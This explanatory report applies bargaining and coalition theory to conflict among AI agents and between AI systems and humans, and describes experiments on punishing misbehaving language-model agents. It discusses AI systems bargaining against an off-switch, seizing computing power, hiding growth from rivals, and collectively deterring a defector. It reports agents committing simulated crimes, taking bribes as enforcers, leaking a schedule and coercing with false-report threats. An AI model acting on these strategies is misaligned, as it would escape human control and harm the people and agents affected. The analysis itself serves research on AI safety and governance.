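The disagreement is partly about how fast one system could pull ahead. Suppose the leading system needs ten weeks to prepare an attack, and its rival needs eight weeks to prepare a defence. If the rival starts one week after the leader, its defence is ready in week nine, before the attack. If it starts three weeks after, the leader can strike first. So the critics' case is strongest if a single system gains a long lead, and weaker if several systems develop side by side.

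### War between humans and AI systems

Goldstein uses the bargaining model to ask whether humans would go to war with AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. A single powerful agent or a large group of copies could wage war without a government. Goldstein excludes systems vastly more powerful than humans because they would have little need to bargain.

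Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about their odds of winning a war. Neither side can work out those odds from benchmark scores, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Humans who are used to treating AI systems as tools may also assume that humans cannot lose.

Some of the issues humans and AI systems would have to negotiate also affect who is stronger afterwards. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems in all later negotiations, while letting AI systems improve themselves would weaken humans. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power. This may be too pessimistic, since in Powell's model a small enough shift still leaves room for a deal.

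Once a war began, it might also be harder to limit than wars between humans. Human armies sometimes stop at a river or spare civilians because each side expects the other to do the same. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt, in which both sides get 0.4 if they limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too.

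Humans and AI systems would have fewer obvious limits to base that confidence on. AI systems might have no civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of human civilians, and their data centres might be in human cities. Goldstein's proposed remedies include measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, trading with AI systems and giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica.

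Some of these problems should be smaller between two AI systems. They may be better at judging each other's abilities, and each would have data centres that the other could agree to spare. But sudden shifts in power would be at least as dangerous, because either system might be the next to become much more capable.

### Why skilled bargainers may still fail to agree

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that AI systems could fail to reach a deal even if they had superhuman bargaining skills and did exactly what their developers wanted. There are usually many possible deals, and each side prefers a different one. Suppose the supermarket's agent supplied two thirds of the data for a joint system and demands a 67% share because it believes that shares should follow contributions, while the retailer's agent demands 50% because it believes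 that shares should be equal. If both have committed to rejecting offers they consider unfair, so that others cannot exploit them, they will not reach a deal, even though either division might be better for both than a fight.

Human societies differ in what they regard as fair. In one common experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Average offers from Western students were usually between 42% and 48%, while those in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems from different developers could likewise learn incompatible standards of fairness during training. They could also learn different assumptions about how others behave, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff.

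More intelligence might not solve this problem, because the systems would also have to agree on a standard of fairness, and each standard favours one of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that capable systems might reason their way to a standard both could tolerate, but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems that do this. Today's developers may find it easier to agree, because they know less about which standard would benefit them. They could train their systems to be compatible or build a single system together. In a close race, however, they may have to choose a design before seeing their competitors' choices.

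### Making deals safer

Verification helps most against bluffing and surprise attacks. Clifton's agenda cites the Treaty on Open Skies, under which governments allowed flights over their territory to monitor military activity. AI agents could allow similar inspections of their data centres, and perhaps of their code. But inspections do not stop an agent from breaking a promise once it becomes strong enough to do so.

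A rising agent can deal with that problem by giving up part of its new strength. In the two-period example, B could avoid the war by giving A enough computing power to keep A's chance of winning above 78%. For the same reason, states that gained territory in European diplomacy were sometimes expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

Gradual exchange can also help when the things being exchanged are a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which the sides never fight if each small concession changes their odds of winning only slightly. War becomes possible if a single concession makes those odds jump. If the side making concessions sets the terms and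 war would destroy 10% of the prize, the jump has to be about 11 percentage points to guarantee war. If the side demanding concessions sets the terms, a much smaller jump can be enough. AI agents could therefore transfer computing power in small batches.

Other agreements would limit the damage if talks failed. One proposal in Clifton's agenda, called surrogate goals, is meant to deflect threats. An agent would adopt an additional, harmless goal and respond to threats against that goal as seriously as to threats against what it really valued. A threatener would then have reason to target the harmless goal, and would do less damage if it carried out the threat.

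Making conflict less destructive can make it more likely. Suppose an agreement reduced the cost of fighting for each of two evenly matched sides, A and B, from 0.1 to 0.02 of what is at stake. The range of shares for A that both sides would accept would shrink from 0.40–0.60 to 0.48–0.52. If the side that struck first then had a 55% chance of winning, no split would keep both sides from attacking. Agents that want to limit the damage from a war therefore also need to reduce the advantage of striking first, for example by letting each side keep backups that the other can't reach.

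## What happens when agents can form alliances and break them?

The bargaining models so far had two sides. With three agents, any two can ally against the third, and either can later switch to the third agent's side. A counter-coalition is an alliance against an agent or group that has become threatening. Fear of a counter-coalition may lead a strong agent to keep its word, but the same freedom to change sides can make every agreement temporary.

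### Dividing a prize by majority

Suppose a parcel company's agent joins the supermarket's and the furniture retailer's agents in running a data centre. They have 1 unit of spare computing time, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. They start with equal shares, but under any division, some pair could both get more by voting for a different one.

| Who agrees to the division | Supermarket | Retailer | Parcel company |
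|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Supermarket and retailer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Retailer and parcel company | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Parcel company and supermarket | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Supermarket and retailer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Retailer and parcel company | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last division is the same as the third, so the cycle can repeat forever. Every change benefits both agents that vote for it, and from the third division on, one of them breaks a deal it has just made.

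No other division would stop this. A pair can vote itself the whole unit, so a division is safe only if every pair already holds at least 1. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts each agent twice, so the agents would need at least 1.5 units between them, and they have only 1. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no group can improve on for all its members. *The Core* (Narahari, 2012) explains that the core of this game is empty.

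Three agents can agree on a stable division if any two of them would produce sufficiently less without the third. Suppose they are building a system worth 1 if all three contribute and *v* if only two do. No pair gains by leaving if its combined share is at least *v*. Adding this condition across the three pairs counts each agent's share twice, which gives 2 ≥ 3*v*, so a stable division exists as long as a pair can produce no more than two thirds of the full value. Shifting alliances are therefore less of a threat to agents that need each other's contributions than to agents dividing something that already exists, which any two of them could take.

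A stable division also exists if no deal can go ahead without one particular agent. The lecture notes *Coalitional games* state that when every group wins either everything or nothing, a stable division exists only if some agent belongs to every winning group. If the parcel company's agent had such a veto, the only stable division would give it the whole unit, because the other two would undercut each other to partner with it. The Shapley value, a less extreme measure of bargaining power, averages what each agent adds over every order in which the three could join. It gives the agent with the veto two thirds and the others one sixth each.

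Agents may keep to a division even when the core is empty. Narahari points out that a binding agreement can prevent members from leaving, and that without one they may still refuse a better offer because they fear where later negotiations will lead. In the cycle above, each agent gets 0.6, 0.4 and 0 in turn, an average of one third, so in the long run it gains nothing over the equal split. Two agents that abandon the equal split gain one sixth each in the first round. If the chance of another round is always 0.8, they can expect four more rounds on average, so they should stay with the equal split if each would lose more than about 0.04 to renegotiation in each of those rounds. AI agents that lose almost nothing by renegotiating would not have this reason to keep the equal split.

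*Rational Instability in the Natural Coalition Forming* (2012) uses a mathematical model to explain why alliances among England, Spain and France kept changing. It concludes that reaching a stable set of alliances takes a lot of computation and complete information, and becomes harder as the number of parties and the links between them grow. Capable AI agents might handle the computation better than governments, but in the majority game no stable division exists.

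### When conspirators fear each other

Foresight matters more when losing a vote means permanent removal. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) model this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group with more than half of the remaining power can expel everyone else for good. The agents that remain at the end share a prize, for example in proportion to their power. Promises are not binding, so allies can turn on each other after an expulsion.

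Suppose three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third.

| Remaining agents | Share of 3 | Share of 4 | Share of 5 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 25% | 33% | 42% | All three stay |
| 3 and 4 | 43% | 57% | – | 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 37.5% | – | 62.5% | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | – | 44% | 56% | 5 expels 4 |

In any pair of the three agents, the stronger one has more than half of the pair's combined power, so it could expel the weaker one once the third agent was gone. The weaker agent foresees this and refuses to conspire against the third, so all three stay.

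The agents do not need to trust each other for this peace to last, and more trust could destroy it. If the agents with 3 and 4 could bind themselves not to betray each other, perhaps by running programs that both can read, they could safely expel the agent with 5. A technology that lets two agents make reliable promises can therefore endanger a third.

If a fourth agent with a power of 6 joins, the total rises to 18, so a group needs more than 9 to expel the others. The first three agents have 12, so they can expel the newcomer and return to the situation in the table, in which no pair risks expelling the third agent. The newcomer could instead ally with the agents that have 3 and 4. That alliance would also hold together, but the agent with 3 would get 3/13, or 23%, instead of 25%. In the model, the alliance that forms is the one with the least total power among those that can win and then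 survive, because its members get the largest shares.

Three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 would expel any newcomer with a power above 5 and below 12, while a newcomer with more than 12 could expel all of them. If the newcomer had a power of only 2, it would combine with the agents that have 3 and 4 to expel the one with 5. It is therefore dangerous to be the strongest agent without having more than half of the total power. Such an agent might do better to stop growing, or to hide how much it has grown.

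Two agents with exactly equal power can conspire more safely, because neither can expel the other. If three agents have powers of 4, 4 and 5, the two equal agents can safely expel the strongest. If their powers are close but all different, the stronger member of any pair could expel the weaker, so all three stay.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups of almost equal agents. A group of four does not stay together, because three of them can expel the fourth and then have no reason to expel anyone else. Expelling anyone from a group of seven takes at least four agents, and the remaining four, five or six would later shrink to three. Some of the agents who supported the first expulsion would then be expelled themselves, so the group of seven stays together. Ten almost equal AI systems would not stay together, since the seven weakest could expel the three strongest without risking further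 expulsions.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The agents must know each other's power and work out every later step, and each must expect the others to do the same. If the agent with 3 considers only its immediate rise from 25% to 43%, the agent with 4 can use its help to expel the agent with 5, then expel the agent with 3 too. Expulsion must also succeed without a destructive fight, and agents must care mainly about their final share. Otherwise, an agent might join a short-lived conspiracy because it could gain a great deal before its partner turned on it.

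The assumption of fixed power may be the least realistic one for AI systems, because captured computers can work for whoever captures them. Suppose the agents with 3 and 4 units capture the third agent's 5 units and divide them so that each ends up with 6. Neither could then expel the other, so betraying the third agent would be safe for both. The third agent could respond to the threat by giving 2 units to the agent with 4. That agent would then have 6 units without a fight and would gain nothing from the plot. All three would survive, but the third agent would have only 3 units left.

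*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which agreements are binding. Once a coalition has signed, it acts as a single rational player and never renegotiates how its members divide the payoff, so conflict remains only between coalitions. Two AI systems that had merged into one successor might behave this way. According to the paper, allowing members to renegotiate would probably materially change its results on whether everyone eventually joins one coalition.

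### Joining the strongest agent or combining against it

Political scientists have long debated whether states usually join the weaker side in a conflict (balancing) or the stronger side (bandwagoning). In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, Stephen Walt (1985) argues that balancing is safer because joining the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". Partners that cannot easily dominate each other need less of this trust. According to a Wikisum summary of Walt's later book, balancing alliances are naturally credible because each member joins to defend itself, while a dominant partner has to sacrifice something to show that it will not turn on its allies.

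Suppose two sides are competing for 100 units, and a third agent must choose which to join. With its help, the stronger side would have a 90% chance of winning and the weaker side a 50% chance. Both promise the agent 40 units if they win, and the agent is sure the weaker side would keep its promise. Joining the weaker side is then worth 20 units on average. Joining the stronger side is worth 36 if that side keeps its promise, so the agent should join it only if it thinks the chance that it will is above 56%.

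Walt expects a threatened state to balance mainly when it is strong enough to affect the outcome, has allies available, and chooses before the war is nearly decided. A weak or isolated state is more likely to give in. Walt also thinks states respond to threats rather than to power alone. A threat depends on a rival's total resources, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. A powerful AI system with a long record of restraint might therefore provoke less resistance than a weaker one that had already attacked somebody.

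Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Walt looked only at states facing a significant external threat, and so missed those that bandwagon (join the stronger side) out of greed. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly to share in the spoils, and Stalin wanted to fight Japan in 1945 for a similar reason. Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany both gained allies as they became stronger. In Schweller's view, states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon when they see an opportunity for gain.

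If AI agents can form and break alliances, their goals would matter as much as their strength. An agent that needs only a modest, secure supply of computing power has good reason to resist a system that could take that supply away, but one that always seeks more may join that system for a share of what it captures. If many agents always seek more, a successful attack could attract allies instead of opponents.

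History gives little reason to rely on balancing, in which threatened parties join forces against a stronger one. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Some systems ended up under a single dominant power. Balancing is probably hardest when attackers have the advantage, one side grows quickly, or threatened parties are slow to change allies. AI agents may be able to change allies very quickly, but they may also face rivals that grow far faster than any state.

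### Can a group of AI systems deter a lone defector?

The forum post *Defect or Cooperate* argues that fear of a counter-coalition could lead even an AI system with no concern for others to cooperate. In its example, ten AI systems each have a tenth of the available computers. One of them, Clippy, wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Clippy can cooperate and keep its tenth, or try to seize everything and risk being destroyed by the other nine. Even if Clippy cooperates, it might lose everything if another system tries to seize control and succeeds.

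| Chance that the group stops a defector | Clippy's expected share if it cooperates | Clippy's expected share if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% |

With ten systems, Clippy should cooperate if the group's chance of stopping a defector is above about 91%. With 100 systems, each would have less to lose, so the threshold would be about 99%. Clippy is hard to deter because it values its last computer as much as its first. If an agent's satisfaction grew only with the square root of its resources, a 76% chance of being stopped would deter it in a group of ten.

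This is cooperation by coercion. The post compares Clippy to a fund manager who follows the rules because the boss is watching closely. The group might also demand to see Clippy's source code, and might destroy Clippy unless it accepted a change to its goals. Clippy might agree if the new goals still let it make plenty of paperclips.

The post does not explain why the other nine would help punish a defector. Suppose each has 10 units and would lose them all if the defector won. Joining the fight uses up 1 unit and raises the chance of victory by 5 percentage points. Joining therefore protects 0.5 of an agent's own units on average, which is less than it uses up, so the agent stays out. If all nine reason this way, nobody fights, even though each agent's help would protect an average of 4.5 units across the group.

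The group could compensate the agents that help punish a defector by dividing its 10 units among them, which would give each of nine helpers about 1.1. But the helpers would then also gain from punishing an innocent agent. A permanent enforcer could settle who fights, but the other agents would have to worry about what it might do with its power.

The calculation also changes if several systems defect together. Suppose the winning side takes everything and divides it equally, and each side's chance of winning follows the earlier formula for shares in a conflict, with a decisiveness of 2.

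| Defectors out of ten | Chance that they win | Expected share for each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 16% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 84% | 12.1% |
| 9 | 99% | 11.0% |

A lone defector gives up a secure 10% for an expected 1.2%, but a group of six or more gains by defecting. Systems that can act together against a cheat can also act together against a minority. Recruiting is risky, though, because a system that approaches six others, each with a 10% chance of exposing the plot, has only a 53% chance of keeping it secret. Rewards for exposing plots could lower that chance.

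The group must also act before the defector becomes too strong. In the post's example, one system's intelligence grows by 20% per period and the others' by 10%. If power grows in proportion to intelligence and all ten systems start equal, the faster one needs 26 periods to become stronger than the other nine combined. If its intelligence doubled every period instead, it would need only four. It could also get ahead by capturing rivals one at a time. After five captures, it would control six tenths of the computers, although each capture might have seemed too small to justify a war.

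Commenters on the post doubted that anyone knew how to destroy an AI system. One accepted that fear of others mostly keeps people from taking over, but suspected that humans' short lives, physical fragility and limited ability to improve themselves matter more. AI systems that can copy and improve themselves would be less limited in these ways, so the group would have to rely more on detecting threats quickly and cutting off computing power.

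Counter-coalitions can support trust or destroy it. If other agents respond quickly and only to real betrayals, an agent can safely devote fewer resources to guarding against its partners. If they combine whenever they would gain from it, even an honest agent needs defences against its own allies. Foresight deters conspiracy when potential conspirators can see that they would be the next victims, as with three agents whose power levels are 3, 4 and 5, but it makes conspiracy easier when they can see that they would be safe. Roughly equal power keeps any one agent from ruling alone but does not prevent a majority from turning on the rest.

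## Can surveillance and punishment produce cooperation, and at what cost?

Agents of roughly equal power can deter a lone cheat only if they notice the cheating and have a reason to punish it. Thomas Hobbes thought people would never manage this without a ruler strong enough to punish any of them. His argument is still the usual starting point for those who think AI systems will need an enforcer.

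### Hobbes's argument for an enforcer

Hobbes assumed that people care above all about staying alive, may do whatever survival requires, and are about equal in strength and intelligence, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. Without "some coercive power", he wrote, "every man will dread and distrust each other", so even those who want peace have reason to arm or strike first. In *Leviathan* (1651), people escape by agreeing to hand their power to a sovereign, who punishes anyone who breaks a promise.

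*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) argues that Hobbes's assumptions about people fit computer agents remarkably well. The assumption of equality may fit them worst, because one AI system could have a thousand times the computing power of another. A system with little to fear from the rest gains little by submitting to a common ruler.

Hobbes's sovereign begins as an enforcer its subjects have agreed to, but its rule becomes coercion if it punishes agents that never consented, or if its subjects want to withdraw and cannot.

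### What deterrence requires

Suppose an agent would gain *g* by betraying its partner. An enforcer detects a betrayal with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *F*. A self-interested agent will stay honest if

*qF* > *g*.

In the delivery agents' prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by betraying its partner. To deter betrayal, an enforcer that detects 10% of betrayals must set a penalty above 10, which is as much as an agent earns in five rounds of mutual cooperation. If it detects only 1%, the penalty must exceed 100.

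Detection rates in human societies are often low. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites figures from New South Wales, where police start legal action within 90 days for about 21% of thefts from a person. At that rate, a thief would have to expect a penalty of almost five times the value of the theft to be deterred.

An enforcer can make up for poor detection by raising penalties, but only until an agent stands to lose everything it has. After that, the enforcer has to watch more closely. Suppose checking one agent's move uses 1.5 units and always reveals a betrayal. Cooperation gives each delivery agent 2 units per round instead of 1, so checking is not worthwhile unless it uses less than 1 unit per agent, and here it uses more.

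| Largest possible penalty | Share of moves to check | Cost of checking per agent | Gain left from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 1.20 | −0.20 |

Agents with little to lose therefore need the most policing. An owner could exploit this by sending out many agents with almost no property. *AgentCity* proposes an agent economy that guards against this by having owners post deposits. The chance of detection, multiplied by the deposit and by the share of it that the system confiscates, must exceed the profit from cheating. For example, if cheating earns 10, and the system catches one cheat in five and confiscates half the deposit, the deposit must exceed 100.

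Punishing honest agents by mistake makes deterrence harder. If the enforcer does this with probability *w*, an honest agent loses *wF* on average, and the condition for deterrence becomes (*q* − *w*)*F* > *g*. With detection at 10% and false convictions at 2%, the penalty must exceed 12.5 instead of 10. At that penalty, honest agents would lose an average of 0.25 per round, a quarter of what they gain from cooperation. If the enforcer punished honest and dishonest agents equally often, no penalty would deter anyone.

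### What happens when people punish and monitor each other

People will pay to punish cheats even when they gain nothing from it. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units per round. Every unit a student contributed to a common project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but lost the contributor money. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could build a relationship with a partner. In half the rounds, students could pay 1 unit to make another member lose 3.

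In the last round without punishment, 59% of students contributed nothing. In the last round with punishment, 78% contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. More than four fifths of the students punished someone at least once. Each unit of punishment cost the punisher and the punished student 4 units in total, so punishment leaves the group better off only if it raises contributions enough to make up for that loss.

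Punishment doesn't always produce cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 units in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In several cities, participants often punished people who had contributed more than they had, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. This was more common in societies with a weak rule of law. Such punishment raises *w*, the term in the deterrence condition for the risk that an honest agent bears.

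Control can also reduce what people do voluntarily. In Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one player received 120 points and chose how many to transfer to a second player, who received double that amount. The second player could set a minimum transfer or leave the choice free. When the available minimum was 10 points, the first player transferred 17.5 on average if it was imposed and 23.0 if it was not. The minimum made the most selfish players give more, but many others gave less because they saw it as a sign of distrust. An AI agent that only maximizes its payoff would not react this way, but some language models might, because they learn from human writing.

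The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations without a ruler to police them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that members often monitored each other as a by-product of their ordinary work. Where farmers took turns using an irrigation channel, the farmer waiting for the next turn could see whether the current user took too long. Penalties were usually small for a first offence and larger for repeated ones.

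*AgentCity* cites laboratory experiments by Ostrom and colleagues in which groups that could not talk achieved 37% of the best possible result, while groups that could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions achieved 97–100%. People also obeyed rules they had made themselves more often than identical rules imposed by others. In a replication with language models, agents reached 100% when sanctions backed their agreements but failed when they could only talk.

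Ostrom's cases suggest that enforcement takes the least effort when the parties agree to it and already see each other's conduct in the course of their work. The delivery agents are in this position if they need each other's records to plan routes, because a false record will soon produce bad forecasts. Agents that meet only once, or whose betrayals leave no trace in their partner's work, would need a separate monitor.

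### Proposals for AI enforcers

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) describes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI agents could pool their power in exchange for protection and order, and jointly restrain selfish systems. Without one, Hendrycks expects agents with different goals to face something like Hobbes's state of nature by default. Hendrycks thinks a Leviathan is the best protection against an AI system that is already malicious, because rules and incentives mainly help to stop such systems from emerging. The paper urges developers to build the infrastructure for cooperation before AI agents depend on something less safe, citing the internet, whose designers gave little thought to security at first.

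*Institutional AI* (2026) describes how such an institution could work without the difficult task of verifying its members' intentions. Agents may keep any goals, even a preference for deceiving others, as long as the institution makes harmful coordination unprofitable on average. A "governance graph" sets out the rules and penalties. The approach depends entirely on deterrence, so the institution must detect enough violations and impose penalties that matter to the agents.

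*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes infrastructure for agents that act for different people. The system signs every message, so one agent cannot pose as another, and delivers messages to a group in a consistent order. Each agent also has a filter that checks incoming messages against the rules for the current task. Institutions can inspect tamper-evident records of conversations and revoke an offender's access.

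One of their experiments shows why filters on individual agents might not be enough. An adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent when the professor was free on one weekday. No single request looked suspicious, and in every run the professor's agent disclosed the free times and named the events on the calendar. The adversary could combine the answers into a weekly schedule. A monitor that read all the conversations might have noticed the pattern, but it would also have learned the professor's schedule.

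### Would AI agents respond to penalties?

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that AI agents do not value money or personal freedom by default, so fines and imprisonment might not deter them. Designers could make agents value these things, but an agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cares about its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, which penalties cannot correct.

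The objection is weaker for advanced agents. An agent with long-term goals usually needs computing power, data or partners to achieve them, so losing access to these would be a real penalty even if the agent didn't value money in itself. But an agent with a single task may have nothing to lose once the task is complete. *AgentCity* instead penalizes human owners and predicts that penalties will become rarer as owners correct their agents. This works only if owners can control their agents and have enough money to lose.

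In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues published an experiment on whether language-model agents respond to punishment. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which agents work, talk, vote and can commit crimes. All ten agents ran on Grok models, because Grok agents had been the most violent in the original simulation. Each agent had 39 tools, including four for crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Violence raised an agent's influence and therefore its wages.

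The researchers compared four ways of dealing with crime, running each five times for three simulated days. In the first, nothing happened to offenders. In the second, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the simulation accepted a valid report as proven with probabilities taken from New South Wales police figures. In the third, a signed record of every action proved any valid report. In the fourth, the software blocked all four crime tools. One agent, Anchor, had a profile that included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", so the table lists the other nine agents' crimes separately.

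| Response to crime | All crimes | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Crime tools blocked | 0 | 0 |

The other agents committed fewer crimes when they could face punishment, but Anchor committed more. Agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. The researchers therefore ran another ten two-day games in which agents could file reports from anywhere. In these games, victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes. The simulation accepted 42% of reports when proof was uncertain and 92% when it used the signed record. Agents committed a total of 154 crimes with uncertain proof and 118 with the record.

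Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in these games and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as further conflict. Reporting was also risky, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

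The penalties were too small to deter a purely self-interested agent, so although these results seem to confirm Kolt's objection, Anchor's behaviour does not show that a sufficient penalty would have failed. The researchers estimated that an agent gained 80 points of influence from intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain, even if every report was proven. To deter such an agent, the penalty for a proven report would have had to exceed about 240 points, or about 500 if proof was uncertain.

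The behavior of the other nine agents is harder to explain, because they held back even though they stood to gain from crime. They committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. Their prompts included the likelihood of proof, so this warning may have influenced them more than the penalties did. If so, a model's response to enforcement may depend heavily on how it is described.

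Blocking an action does not depend on what agents care about. In eight runs across the first two studies, the software stopped all 124 attempted crimes, 109 of them by Anchor. But it could recognize only particular tool calls, so agents could still use permitted messages to mislead others or collude to harm another agent. In one run with a quota for each type of crime, agents switched to punching once they had used up their intimidation quota. The researchers did not measure what honest agents might lose under stricter rules. Blocking would also be much harder outside a shared platform, where agents can act without going through software that could stop them.

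### Enforcers that take bribes

A second study from November 2026, *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), gave an AI agent the power to punish. It consisted of 4,320 games, each with five players and 15 rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and could contribute some to a common pool. Each contributed point returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the game. One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others. The points taken in fines disappeared, so punishment reduced the group's total earnings.

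In some games, players could also send points to each other, including the leader. A leader could accept a player's points and still fine that player. In a third set of games, a script controlled one player, which never contributed and offered the leader 1 point per round. Baltaji and Varshney ran each version with and without a public history of contributions, fines, offers to the leader and the leader's responses.

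The table shows the group's average earnings per round when the leader was told only to maximize its own earnings. If nobody contributed or paid a fine, the group would earn 50. If everyone contributed everything, it would earn 125 on average across the three rates of return.

| Model and conditions | Fines only | Payments allowed | One paying free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no public history | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 |
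| GPT-5.6 Luna, public history | 98.4 | 78.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no public history | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, public history | 81.8 | 76.5 | 58.0 |

Earnings fell in every row once players could make payments, but for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined players less if those players had paid them. Without a public history, self-interested leaders fined players who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 if the player had offered them a payment. At a return of 0.5, a player gains 5 points by keeping all 10 instead of contributing them. A fine of 7.7 makes this unprofitable, but a player who pays the leader 1 point and is fined 1.8 still comes out 2.2 ahead. Luna leaders told to put the group's earnings first also fined paying players less, by an average of 0.7 points instead of 2.3.

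Claude Haiku players rarely offered payments, and their leaders did not reward the few who did. Self-interested Haiku leaders imposed larger fines when payments were possible, even on players who had offered nothing, and contributions fell. An honest enforcer can therefore still leave a group worse off if the losses from its punishments exceed the gains from the cooperation they produce.

Leaders who put the group first were no better than self-interested leaders at getting others to contribute. When only fines were available and there was no public history, Haiku players contributed 2.1 points under leaders who put the group first and 6.2 under self-interested ones. Luna players contributed 5.7 and 7.5. One possible reason is that each fine immediately lowers the group's earnings, so a leader who wants to raise them is reluctant to punish, and players who notice this are less afraid of being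 fined.

Making everything public can worsen the effects of bribery. In groups with the paying free rider and a self-interested Luna leader, the public history halved the other players' contributions, from 6.3 points to 3.2. They could now see that somebody was contributing nothing and going unpunished. Haiku groups with the free rider also earned 4–9% less when the history was public. The public history helped in one case, raising earnings by 9% when Haiku leaders put the group first and there was no scripted free rider.

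The players could see misconduct but could not remove the leader, which may be why transparency helped so little. The experiment also revealed contributions and punishments together, so it cannot show which discouraged the players. It used the same model for every role, and the leader never changed. A public history might have worked better with elections or a mix of models.

### Who restrains the enforcer?

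A dishonest enforcer can do more damage than a bribed one by punishing innocent agents. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organizations. In half of the 20 runs, one organization hosted the platform for all three. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. In five of these runs, a script made the host cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, erasing the evidence and filing false reports against the other organizations' agents.

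The cheating host allowed 71 crimes and rejected all 42 complaints about them. It upheld all 55 of its false reports and punished an innocent agent each time. The victims did little to protect themselves. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organization's agents.

The other ten runs had no host. An action took effect only if the other two organizations' computers accepted it, and an organization could not judge its own agents. The same cheats produced no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers acknowledge that the design made this result almost certain. They also developed the record system they were testing, and the agents had no way to attack it. The study did not test two organizations cheating together, which could have been much harder to stop. Each false report went to the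 one organization that was neither the accuser nor the accused, so the system depended on that organization's honesty.

*AgentCity* relies on a panel of human judges and tries to make bribing them too expensive. Each judge puts down a deposit, and the deposits together equal the value of the project. With seven judges, an attacker must bribe five of them and cover their deposits, which are worth 71% of the project. But this assumes that a corrupt judge is sure to lose the deposit. If judges saw only a 10% chance of exposure, bribes worth about 7% of the project might be enough. Somebody also has to watch the judges, and *AgentCity* acknowledges that nothing protects the system if they and most of the agents are dishonest.

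Replacing human judges with AI monitors would make it cheaper to watch fast-moving agents, but Kolt warns that the monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. If people had come to depend on a monitor, its failure could be worse than having no monitor.

Agents can also abuse an honest enforcer by threatening to report each other. In one experiment by Chugh and colleagues, a student's agent threatened to report a professor for discrimination unless the professor's agent gave up an existing appointment. The threat worked in 30% of runs when every agent used GPT-5.4, and in 10% when one used Claude Opus 4.8. More severe penalties make such threats more powerful, unless the institution also punishes false reports.

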